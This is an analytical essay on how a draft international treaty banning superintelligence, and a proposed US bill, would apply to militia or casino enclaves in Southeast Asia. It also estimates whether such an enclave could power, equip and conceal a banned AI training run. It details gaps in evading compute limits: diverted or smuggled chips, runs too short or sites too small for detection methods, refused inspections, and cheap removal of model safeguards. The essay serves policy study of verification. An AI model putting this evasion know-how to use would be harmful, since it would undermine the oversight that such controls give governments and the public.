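Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote what is probably the most detailed public text of an AI prohibition, a draft treaty from November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the draft. It has no clause on special economic zones or leased land, so its effect on an enclave depends on its general rules about what each party must prevent, and where.

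### The limits on training and chips

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. Many of these models are freely available and nobody can recall them, but a treaty could still stop people from making large improvements to them.

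The ban would also require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, whether housed together or networked, to be in a facility that the government has declared to an international technical body. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor their use.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because a small cluster is too slow for a banned run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would reach it in about 12 days. The researchers think intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips, but say it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. An enclave that could obtain and power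 1,000 chips might therefore complete a banned run before anyone noticed.

### What "borders and jurisdictions" covers

Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". A party's borders include land it leases to others, and "jurisdictions" adds places abroad where it has legal authority, such as the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

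The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for inspections, goes further by letting a party request an inspection on another party's territory or "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that party. Control means actual power over a place, with or without a legal right to it. It therefore includes a neighbor's land that a party's army occupies, even if the party denies having legal authority there.

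Where a militia holds the ground, "control" does not bind the militia, because only states can join the convention. The word matters if another state backs the militia. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for abuses in Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova, because the separatists there survived through Russian support. The court also found that Moldova, though it had lost control of the area, still had to take whatever diplomatic, legal and other steps it could. At Shwe Kokko the militia's main state ally is Myanmar's own army, so adding "control" to the AI treaty would change little. It would matter more if a neighboring government armed and directed the group that sheltered a data center.

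The convention also requires each party to outlaw chemical weapons throughout its territory and not to permit them in any place under its control. A government that has lost control of a district can meet the first duty by passing a law, and it does not violate the second if a militia there ignores that law. Article I of the AI draft does not separate these duties. Read literally, it would put Myanmar in breach as soon as a banned run began at Shwe Kokko, even if its government could not have stopped it.

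Lawyers often read a duty to prevent something as a duty to take all reasonable steps, and a tribunal might read Article I that way. That lenient reading would give an excuse to any government that benefits from its militia, but a strict one would discourage weak states from joining, because they would be promising something they cannot deliver. A better text would set out what a party must do if it doesn't control part of its territory, such as declaring the area, reporting what it knows and consenting in advance to outside inspection.

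The table applies the draft to three possible hosts.

| | Laos, as a party | Myanmar, as a party | A state outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in breach | Laos, for failing to prevent the run | Myanmar on a strict reading, and arguably not on a lenient one | Not the host, but perhaps parties whose companies helped |
| Who can inspect | International inspectors, once Laos gives them access | The same inspectors on paper, but only if the militia lets them in | Nobody has a right to enter |
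| Remedies short of force | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions | The same, though Myanmar may be unable to hand over the chips | Refusal to sell chips, trade and asset restrictions, visa bans |
| Possible target of force | The data center | The data center, on land the militia holds | The data center, on the land of a state that never agreed to the rules |

### A party that profits from the zone

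If Laos joined the agreement and a tenant of the Golden Triangle zone carried out a banned run, Laos would violate Articles I and IV. It would also violate Article V if the chips were in an undeclared building. Kings Romans and the tenant would not violate the agreement, since neither is a state, but Laos would have to stop them under its own law. If Laos discovered the run first, Article IV would require it to halt the run and report it.

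Laos could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that a private company polices the zone. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what a company does when it exercises public powers under the state's law. If guards with such powers turned inspectors away, Laos would be as responsible as if its own police had done it.

Article VII allows continuous monitoring of declared data centers through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of electricity use and other checks. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. An enclave could therefore host a lawful AI data center under supervision, and the inspectors' main concern would be a second, hidden one.

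Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected hidden site. The agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve the request unanimously. Laos would then have 24 hours to give access. During that time, other parties could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, which would make it harder to truck the chips away. The raids since 2022 suggest that Laos could open the zone if its ministers wanted to. They had less reason to hurry during those raids, whereas an inspection would give them one day to decide whether to confront an investor whose project the state partly owns.

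Article XI provides a slower procedure for disputes. Laos would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to provide an explanation. A developer with 1,000 chips could complete over a third of a banned run in those five days, so a party with good evidence should ask for an inspection at once. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require Laos to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force under Article XII.

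Article V contains a milder remedy that may suit Laos better. The technical body can require a party to move its chips to fewer sites. The clause is meant to keep the number of sites manageable, but the body could also use it to make Laos move chips from the Golden Triangle zone to Vientiane, where the government has more control. Laos would keep the industry, and nobody would first have to prove that Kings Romans had done anything wrong.

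The company's payments to Lao officials would interfere with enforcement mainly before inspectors arrived. Every 90 days, Laos would have to give the technical body an updated register of its chip clusters, with their locations and any available serial numbers. An official whose bonus depends on the zone's profits might leave a building off the register or warn its operator about a visit. International inspectors would not work for the Lao government, so the payments should affect them less.

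The draft also tries to get information from insiders by voiding secrecy clauses in their contracts and offering asylum to informants and their families. This might work well with foreign engineers, who could find work elsewhere. It would be less useful to employees who could not leave, and Kings Romans has taken an employee's passport before.

### A party that cannot enter without its militia's consent

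Article X requires the country where a site is located to give inspectors access. Myanmar's government could sign a permit for Shwe Kokko, but the Karen National Army's guards could still refuse to let inspectors in, or demand money or political recognition in return. If Thailand were a party, its officials could at least watch the buildings from the Thai side of the river and search vehicles that crossed.

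Taiwan offers a partial precedent for inspecting a place whose authorities cannot sign the treaty. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories. In principle, the technical body could also reach such an agreement with a militia. But Taiwan has a functioning government and depends on foreign trade, while the militia earns much of its money from businesses that avoid outside scrutiny. Myanmar's government would probably object to an agreement that treated Chit Thu as the lawful authority.

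Myanmar's membership could also make chips easier to buy. Article VI creates a presumption of approval for chip sales to parties and a presumption of denial for sales to anyone else. A company in Yangon could order chips for a declared data center and then divert them to Shwe Kokko. The technical body would track new chips until they were installed, and later transfers would require 14 days' notice and its approval. It should therefore notice missing chips, but by then they might already be behind the militia's checkpoints. The body could reduce this risk by refusing sales to Myanmar until the government controlled the border, but Myanmar might then see little reason to remain a party, since it would have lost the main benefit of membership.

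Article XI's remedies would mostly fall on the government. The council could order Myanmar to give up hardware that the militia held, or call for sanctions on a country already under many. This would be unfair if the government had no way to act, but the army demolished dozens of buildings at Shwe Kokko in 2026, and it has left Chit Thu in place largely because it needs his soldiers. Pressure on the government, especially from China, could make that arrangement harder to maintain.

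If other measures failed, Article XII would let any party take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The target can be a "State or other actor", which covers a militia or a company. A party would need credible evidence that the target was trying to develop superintelligence, but Article II presumes that aim in anyone whose unauthorized AI development breaks the training limits. Evidence of a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be enough, without proof of the developer's intent. The presumption does not clearly apply to undeclared chips that have not yet trained anything.

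By joining, Myanmar would have agreed not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. That would make a strike on Shwe Kokko easier to defend legally than one in a country outside the agreement. The militia would have made no such promise and could respond by closing the border crossing or attacking people on the Thai side.

### A state outside the agreement that sells a lease

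Treaties bind only the states that accept them, so a state that never joined could lease land for a banned data center without violating the agreement. The concession holder would not be in breach either. The draft treaty would therefore have to restrict the people and companies that supplied the project from member countries.

Article VIII forbids parties to assist prohibited research by funding it, hosting it or providing chips for it. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The draft holds each party responsible for the activity under its jurisdiction. The article covers research, such as work on more efficient training methods, but does not clearly cover a training run that uses known methods.

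Article IV, which limits training runs, forbids a party to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction", even if the chips are elsewhere. An American company that ran the enclave's computers from California would fall under the rule. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if the company created a separate company in the host state and let that company do the training. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly closes this kind of gap by requiring each party to extend its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are. The AI draft could add the same duty and extend it to companies that a party's citizens own or control.

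No one would have a right to inspect the site. The council could ask the host for information, and parties could monitor the site through satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Article VI would make new chips hard to obtain legally, and parties could restrict trade, freeze assets or deny visas before considering force. Under Article XII, parties would claim a right to act against non-parties as self-defense under the United Nations Charter. A state outside the treaty could object that it never accepted this claim, and lawyers disagree about how far self-defense covers a danger that has not yet appeared.

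A state could not easily sign the treaty, import chips and then withdraw to sell a lease. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the warning of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions. They also mention a safeguard that they leave out of the draft. Important AI infrastructure could be put in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Under that arrangement, a leased site abroad could help enforce the ban.

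### Whether American and Chinese leadership would be enough

Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China could bring nearly every other state into the agreement. The two do most of the leading AI development, and their military and economic influence gives others a reason to follow. Members would gain security and supervised access to AI, while sanctions could persuade some reluctant states. If a country still refused, the coalition would try to keep it from acquiring enough chips to matter. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

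Control over chips supports this argument. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through this narrow supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. It adds that export controls limit how many countries have large numbers of chips, and therefore how many governments must cooperate. An enclave with a cooperative landlord would still have to get its chips past these controls.

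The history of the casino towns suggests that superpower pressure works on some enclaves but not others. China emptied Boten's casinos by acting from its own side of the border, and Laos carried out its largest raids in the Golden Triangle zone after Chinese pressure. But American sanctions on Zhao Wei and Chit Thu did not close their enclaves, and China has had less success around Myawaddy than near its own border. Pressure seems most reliable where the enclave needs something the superpower can withhold. An enclave that hosted AI data centers would meet that condition better than the gambling and fraud enclaves did, because it would need AI chips, unless it had stockpiled them before the ban.

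Leadership by China and the United States could also make enforcement uneven. Either could refuse to approve an inspection of a site in an ally's territory or of a business with friends in its own government. The council also reviews the use of force and needs consensus to act, so if either country bombed an enclave on weak evidence, it could block a finding against itself. Some smaller countries might stay out as a result. Scher and colleagues accept unequal power because they do not think an agreement could work without both countries. They are probably right, but a rule that automatically triggered an inspection when, say, chips went missing would leave less room for favoritism.

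Even a legal attack could harm many civilians, because the buildings around a data center in an enclave could be full of hotel workers or people held by traffickers. The draft's instruction to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" leaves the attacker a lot of discretion. Economic pressure can also hurt the wrong people, as the shortages in Myawaddy did. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat makes an attack less likely to be necessary. This argument is more persuasive for a commercial host than for a government that wants superintelligence as a weapon. A casino company would be risking its whole city for rent from the data center, so even a small chance of a strike could make the deal unattractive.

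A larger difficulty for now is that the American and Chinese presidents have not agreed to lead an effort to limit AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Chinese President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week, and several American politicians and campaigners urged the two men to negotiate limits.

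### Whether the American bill reaches companies abroad

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill, which is not law, would create a national ban in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, states that no "person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence, and that advanced AI development would be paused until a new federal department had set safety rules. A person who violated or tried to circumvent the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

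The summary does not explicitly address an American company that trains a model in another country. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and general words such as "any person" are usually not enough. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill, expressly prohibits "United States persons" from advancing AI capabilities within China. If the Sanders-Casar bill used similar wording without limiting it to one country, it would cover an American company in an enclave.

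Even without those words, the rule against circumvention might apply if executives in the United States planned to move a banned project to an enclave, because prosecutors could point to what the executives did at home. They would have a harder case against a foreign subsidiary that made its own decisions, and a foreign company with no American operations would probably be out of reach.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would similarly restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against AI's risks, as well as halt new data centers in the United States. Such controls could stop an enclave from getting American chips even if American courts had no authority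 over the people running it.

Critics object that the United States would be acting alone. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), a press release from a Washington technology policy institute, argues that the ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has traits the bill would prohibit. If that is right, companies would lose more at home and have a stronger reason to move.

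If only the United States had a ban, developers could move to any country with reliable electricity, ordinary courts and a government that welcomed the investment, so they would not need an enclave. A militia's town or a casino company's zone would become attractive only after most such countries had joined the ban. The American bill would begin that process by requiring the new AI department and the State Department to pursue international agreements. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause until such an agreement exists.

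## Whether an enclave could power, equip and connect an AI data center

An enclave like Shwe Kokko could probably find enough electricity for training runs that the draft treaty would ban. AI chips would be harder to get, because a few foreign companies make them and the treaty would track their sale. Whether an enclave could get enough chips depends on the size of the training runs the treaty bans and on how quickly better training methods reduce the computing a developer needs.

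### What 8 megawatts could run

Shwe Kokko's power contract with Thailand, which ended in 2023, was for 8 megawatts, according to Phaicharoen and Boonreak. There is no public sign that anyone planned an AI data center there, but the contract gives a realistic size for an example. The calculation assumes that:

- the data center gets the full 8 megawatts day and night, so the city's hotels and offices use other sources
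- each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling (the chip alone draws 0.7 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis)
- each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training
- sixteen chips cost $500,000, the estimate that accompanies the draft treaty.

On these assumptions, the contracted power would run about 5,700 chips. The chips would cost about $180 million, slightly less than the $192 million a year that Shwe Kokko reportedly earned for the army and the militia. The building, power equipment and cooling would cost extra. The chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in about 5 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 500 days.

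Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would allow outside a declared facility, would draw about 22 kilowatts. They would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculated shorter times, which imply that each chip works about 2.5 times as fast. A developer might reach that speed with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. The 8-megawatt site would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

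Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, does more computation with the same electricity. A rack of 72 draws up to 230 kilowatts, according to Hashrate Index. If cooling and other losses add 40 percent, 8 megawatts would run 24 racks, or 1,728 chips. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists a peak of 1.75×10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second for each chip. At 40 percent of that speed, the site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and 10²⁶ in about 96 days.

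Most of this improvement comes from the 8-bit format. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at 4.4 times its 16-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic, the Rubin site would therefore need about 420 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, not much less than the H100 site would need.

| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 5,700 H100s (8 MW) | 1,728 Rubin chips (8 MW, 8-bit) |
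|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 73 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 5 days | 1 day |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 51 days | 10 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | 17 months | 3 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 14 years | 2.6 years |

The example is tiny by AI industry standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's in New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, and that the second largest, Colossus 2, had about 946. Either site could run more than a hundred times as many chips as Shwe Kokko's contract could, so an enclave of this size could not keep up with leading companies that were free to build. Under a ban, those companies would have stopped, and the enclave would only have to exceed the limit that everyone else was following.

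### Where a ban sets its limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four published proposals for a maximum training run size, which differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The draft treaty has the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two set it at 10²⁷. The 8-megawatt site could exceed the lowest limit within a week but would need years to exceed the highest, even with Rubin chips. One of the two proposals with the highest limit would also ban any site that computes faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second. That would rule out the 8-megawatt site outright if it used Rubin chips, but probably not if it used H100s.

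A high limit is useful only if models below it are safe, and recent evidence makes that harder to assume. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. He said these included some that advanced the frontier of AI. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably used more. Even so, 5,700 H100s could supply enough compute for any one of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year and a half.

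An enclave's developer might not be able to match the models. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and the developer would not have its methods, data or researchers. But methods spread, and each improvement shortens the times in the table. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 get about three times as much out of the same computing. With them, a 17-month training run would take under six months.

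Small sites may benefit less from such improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In one of his examples, which uses invented numbers, a method improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. This is reassuring about a cluster of 16 chips, but less so about an 8-megawatt site, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under two months.

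McCandlish concludes that regulators should consider what a model can do as well as the size of its training run. Anthropic now suggests that regulation of large developers should begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure it used to support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) examines limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms but not for the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It would also be difficult to apply in an enclave, because someone has to test the model and the developer could refuse. Inspectors can at least check a limit on computing by estimating the amount used from the number of chips and how long they ran.

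### Electricity and cooling

No known enclave produces all its own electricity at this scale from local sources. Shwe Kokko ran on diesel generators after Thailand cut the power, and generators could also run a data center for as long as fuel arrived. Supplying 8 megawatts takes about 48,000 liters of diesel a day, by the rough calculation used for the city's old contract. A 5-day run would need about 240,000 liters, which would cost less than $1 million even at Myawaddy's crisis prices. A 17-month run would need about 24 million liters. A fuel blockade could stop the 17-month run, but the developer could have stored enough fuel for the 5-day run beforehand.

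Training is also hard on generators because the chips compute together, then pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models these pauses as happening about once a second, with power use falling by about 30 percent each time. At the example site, power use would swing by roughly 2 megawatts every second. The operator would probably need batteries or similar equipment to protect the generators, and Thailand's 2025 export ban covered batteries. A power failure would not necessarily ruin the training run, since developers regularly save their progress, but frequent failures could make it take much longer.

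Cooling is easier for an enclave to provide. Shwe Kokko is beside a river, and its hotels already need large air-conditioning systems. Rubin racks use only liquid cooling and accept water as warm as 45°C, so they need no refrigeration in most climates, according to Hashrate Index. The enclave would have to import the pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, but many industries use them, so a treaty could not restrict them as tightly as AI chips.

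### Chips and spare parts

An enclave cannot make AI chips or get them from a local supplier. Koopmanschap and Barten point to how few suppliers there are, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the Dutch machine maker ASML and the only three companies that produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. They expect secret factories for leading AI chips to remain impractical for years. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, an enclave would have to rely mainly on diverted chips or chips made before the tracking began.

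Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the example site would need about one part in 2,800. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Many of those chips could probably be traced with more work, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Most of these are presumably in ordinary businesses, but an enclave would need only a small share of them.

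American export controls already cover the casino towns' host states. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to a list of countries that includes Laos and Myanmar but not Honduras. In January 2026 the United States loosened the rules for some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 chip. Because the controls change with American policy toward rivals, they are a weaker barrier than a treaty that both the United States and China enforced.

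Smugglers have already moved chips on the scale of the example. In December 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At the draft treaty's price, that is about 5,100 H100s. The network was supplying China, which has many buyers and busy trade routes, whereas a delivery to a militia town would attract more attention at the last border. But the case shows that a licensing rule alone does not stop smugglers from diverting thousands of chips.

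Location checks could help investigators notice such a diversion sooner. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that proves roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick answer means the chip must be nearby. A thief who copied the chip's secret key could fake the answer from somewhere else, so the chip would need strong protection against tampering. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can show owners where their chips are, but a smuggler who owns the chips could choose not to use it.

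This method works less well for border enclaves. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a thousandth of a second, so the test can only place a chip within a region. It should detect that chips registered in Bangkok had moved to Shwe Kokko, but it could not reliably show which bank of the Moei River they were on. Inspectors would therefore have to visit any large site registered close to an enclave and count its chips. Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspections practical immediately if the host lets inspectors in, and Thailand could admit them on its side of the river.

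Once the chips were running, some would fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them from problems with the chips. At the same rate, the example site would have about 8 chip problems in a 5-day run and 800 in a 17-month run. A restart would fix some of these. Technicians can replace a tray of Rubin chips in about five minutes, according to Hashrate Index, but the operator of the longer run would need hundreds of spare chips or a smuggling route that stayed open.

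### Staff and data connections

Shwe Kokko and the Golden Triangle zone brought in thousands of foreign workers, some by force. An AI data center needs far fewer people, perhaps a few dozen technicians on site, but they would be harder to find. Engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together have well-paid legal jobs elsewhere, at least until a ban closes their employers. The researchers who design the training run could work from another country, but they would then be within reach of that country's police, as HavenCo's customers on land were.

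A training run needs little internet traffic because most of its data passes between chips in the same building. The text for a large run might fill a few dozen terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives, and the finished model is smaller still. Cutting the internet cables would do less damage to a training site than to a scam center, which has to reach its victims every day. Losing the cables would matter more if the owner wanted to sell AI services from the enclave, though Starlink could carry a lot of text.

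Connections would matter more if a developer tried to combine several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers of about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. The sites would have to exchange results throughout the run, so outside network companies could interrupt it. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors could restrict the data lines into a declared site so that its chips could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

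### Finding the data center

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six independent ways to check whether developers are following the rules. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that read data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues believe the combination could give governments confidence in an agreement, but much of the technology does not yet exist or needs testing.

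An enclave that refused entry would make most of this system unusable. Inspectors could not attach devices to the chips or interview the staff, and security features in the chips would help only if they had been installed before the chips were diverted and still worked. That leaves informants and intelligence agencies, supported by satellite images and public records. Baker and colleagues also concentrate on work that takes thousands of chips several months. The 17-month run in the example fits that description, but the 5-day run does not, even though it would break the draft treaty's limit.

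Sales records are most useful before the chips arrive. A company that bought several thousand chips and could not show them to inspectors would be an obvious suspect. Epoch AI's researchers also use building permits and company announcements to find data centers, but neither is likely to reveal one in a militia town. Their list mainly covers sites that will eventually reach about 100 megawatts, and they acknowledge that smaller ones are harder to find.

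Large data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a computer program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in such images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between those two sizes, so it doesn't show whether the program would find the 8-megawatt site. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt figure comes from this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

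A row of cooling towers would also be easier to notice beside a small warehouse than in a city full of hotels. The night-time images that researchers used to follow Shwe Kokko's growth would be little help, because a data center can use megawatts of power without emitting much light. Thermal cameras would be more useful, but heat is an uncertain guide to computing power because chips differ in efficiency. For example, 10 megawatts of Rubin chips can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 20,000 H100s.

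Electricity records would give a better indication if the power came from an outside utility. A data center uses a lot of power at all hours, though a scam compound with night shifts may look similar in monthly bills. The rapid swings in power use during a training run are more distinctive, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* studies how a meter could detect them. An operator might smooth the swings for ordinary technical reasons, but a meter on the smoothing equipment would still record them. The study tested its method on synthetic data because companies keep measurements from whole data centers secret. The method also requires someone to install a meter, which the Thai utility could do on its own lines but not on a generator behind the militia's checkpoints.

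Informants may be the best source of information about a site like this. Thousands of people passed through the scam compounds, and many talked after they left. A data center with a small, well-paid staff would produce fewer witnesses, and Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. But drivers, electricians and fuel dealers would see unusual deliveries, and could tell investigators which building to watch even if they did not know what the machines were for.

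### Protection without secrecy

The known enclaves were easy to find. Shwe Kokko's towers were visible from the Thai bank of the Moei, and the city survived because nobody who wanted to close it was both able and willing to overcome the militia. A developer who wanted to avoid notice would have little reason to choose one of the most closely watched towns in Southeast Asia. An enclave would suit a developer who expected to be discovered and wanted armed guards or a friendly government to delay enforcement.

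How long that delay has to last depends on the training run. After Wang Xing's rescue in January 2025, Thailand took about a month to cut the power to Myawaddy, which was fast for a decision with diplomatic and economic drawbacks. In that month, the example site could have finished several runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵ with H100s. Once a run was finished, the owner could have sent a copy of the model elsewhere, and demolishing the building would then prevent further training there without recovering the model.

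Governments could still act before a short run started, because the owner would first have to collect thousands of chips, install them and connect a large power supply. This would probably take months, and it is the best time for outsiders to intervene. They could also intervene during a run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and the longer it lasted, the more fuel and spare parts the site would need from outside.

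### Running and adapting existing models

Many uses of AI don't require a large training run. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, a powerful Chinese model from 2025 that anyone can download. They would draw about 0.3 percent of the power in Shwe Kokko's old supply contract and fit in an ordinary server room. The draft treaty would allow this because it lets people keep using existing models.

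The 8-megawatt site could reach the draft's lower limit for further training of those models, 10²³ FLOP, in about 12 hours, and 16 H100s could reach it in about six months. Many useful changes, such as teaching a model a narrow skill or removing its safeguards, take much less compute, so a small group could make them while staying under the limit.

Baker and colleagues do not claim that their methods would catch work on this scale. It needs so few people that informants may never hear of it, and measurements of power use are too imprecise to detect it. Security features in the chips, or devices that read data from them, might help keep a powerful new model from leaking, but they cannot recall one that is already public. Someone who only wanted to run or adapt such a model would not need an enclave's protection, because the equipment would attract little attention in an ordinary office. But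 serving millions of users would take many more chips and a reliable connection to customers.
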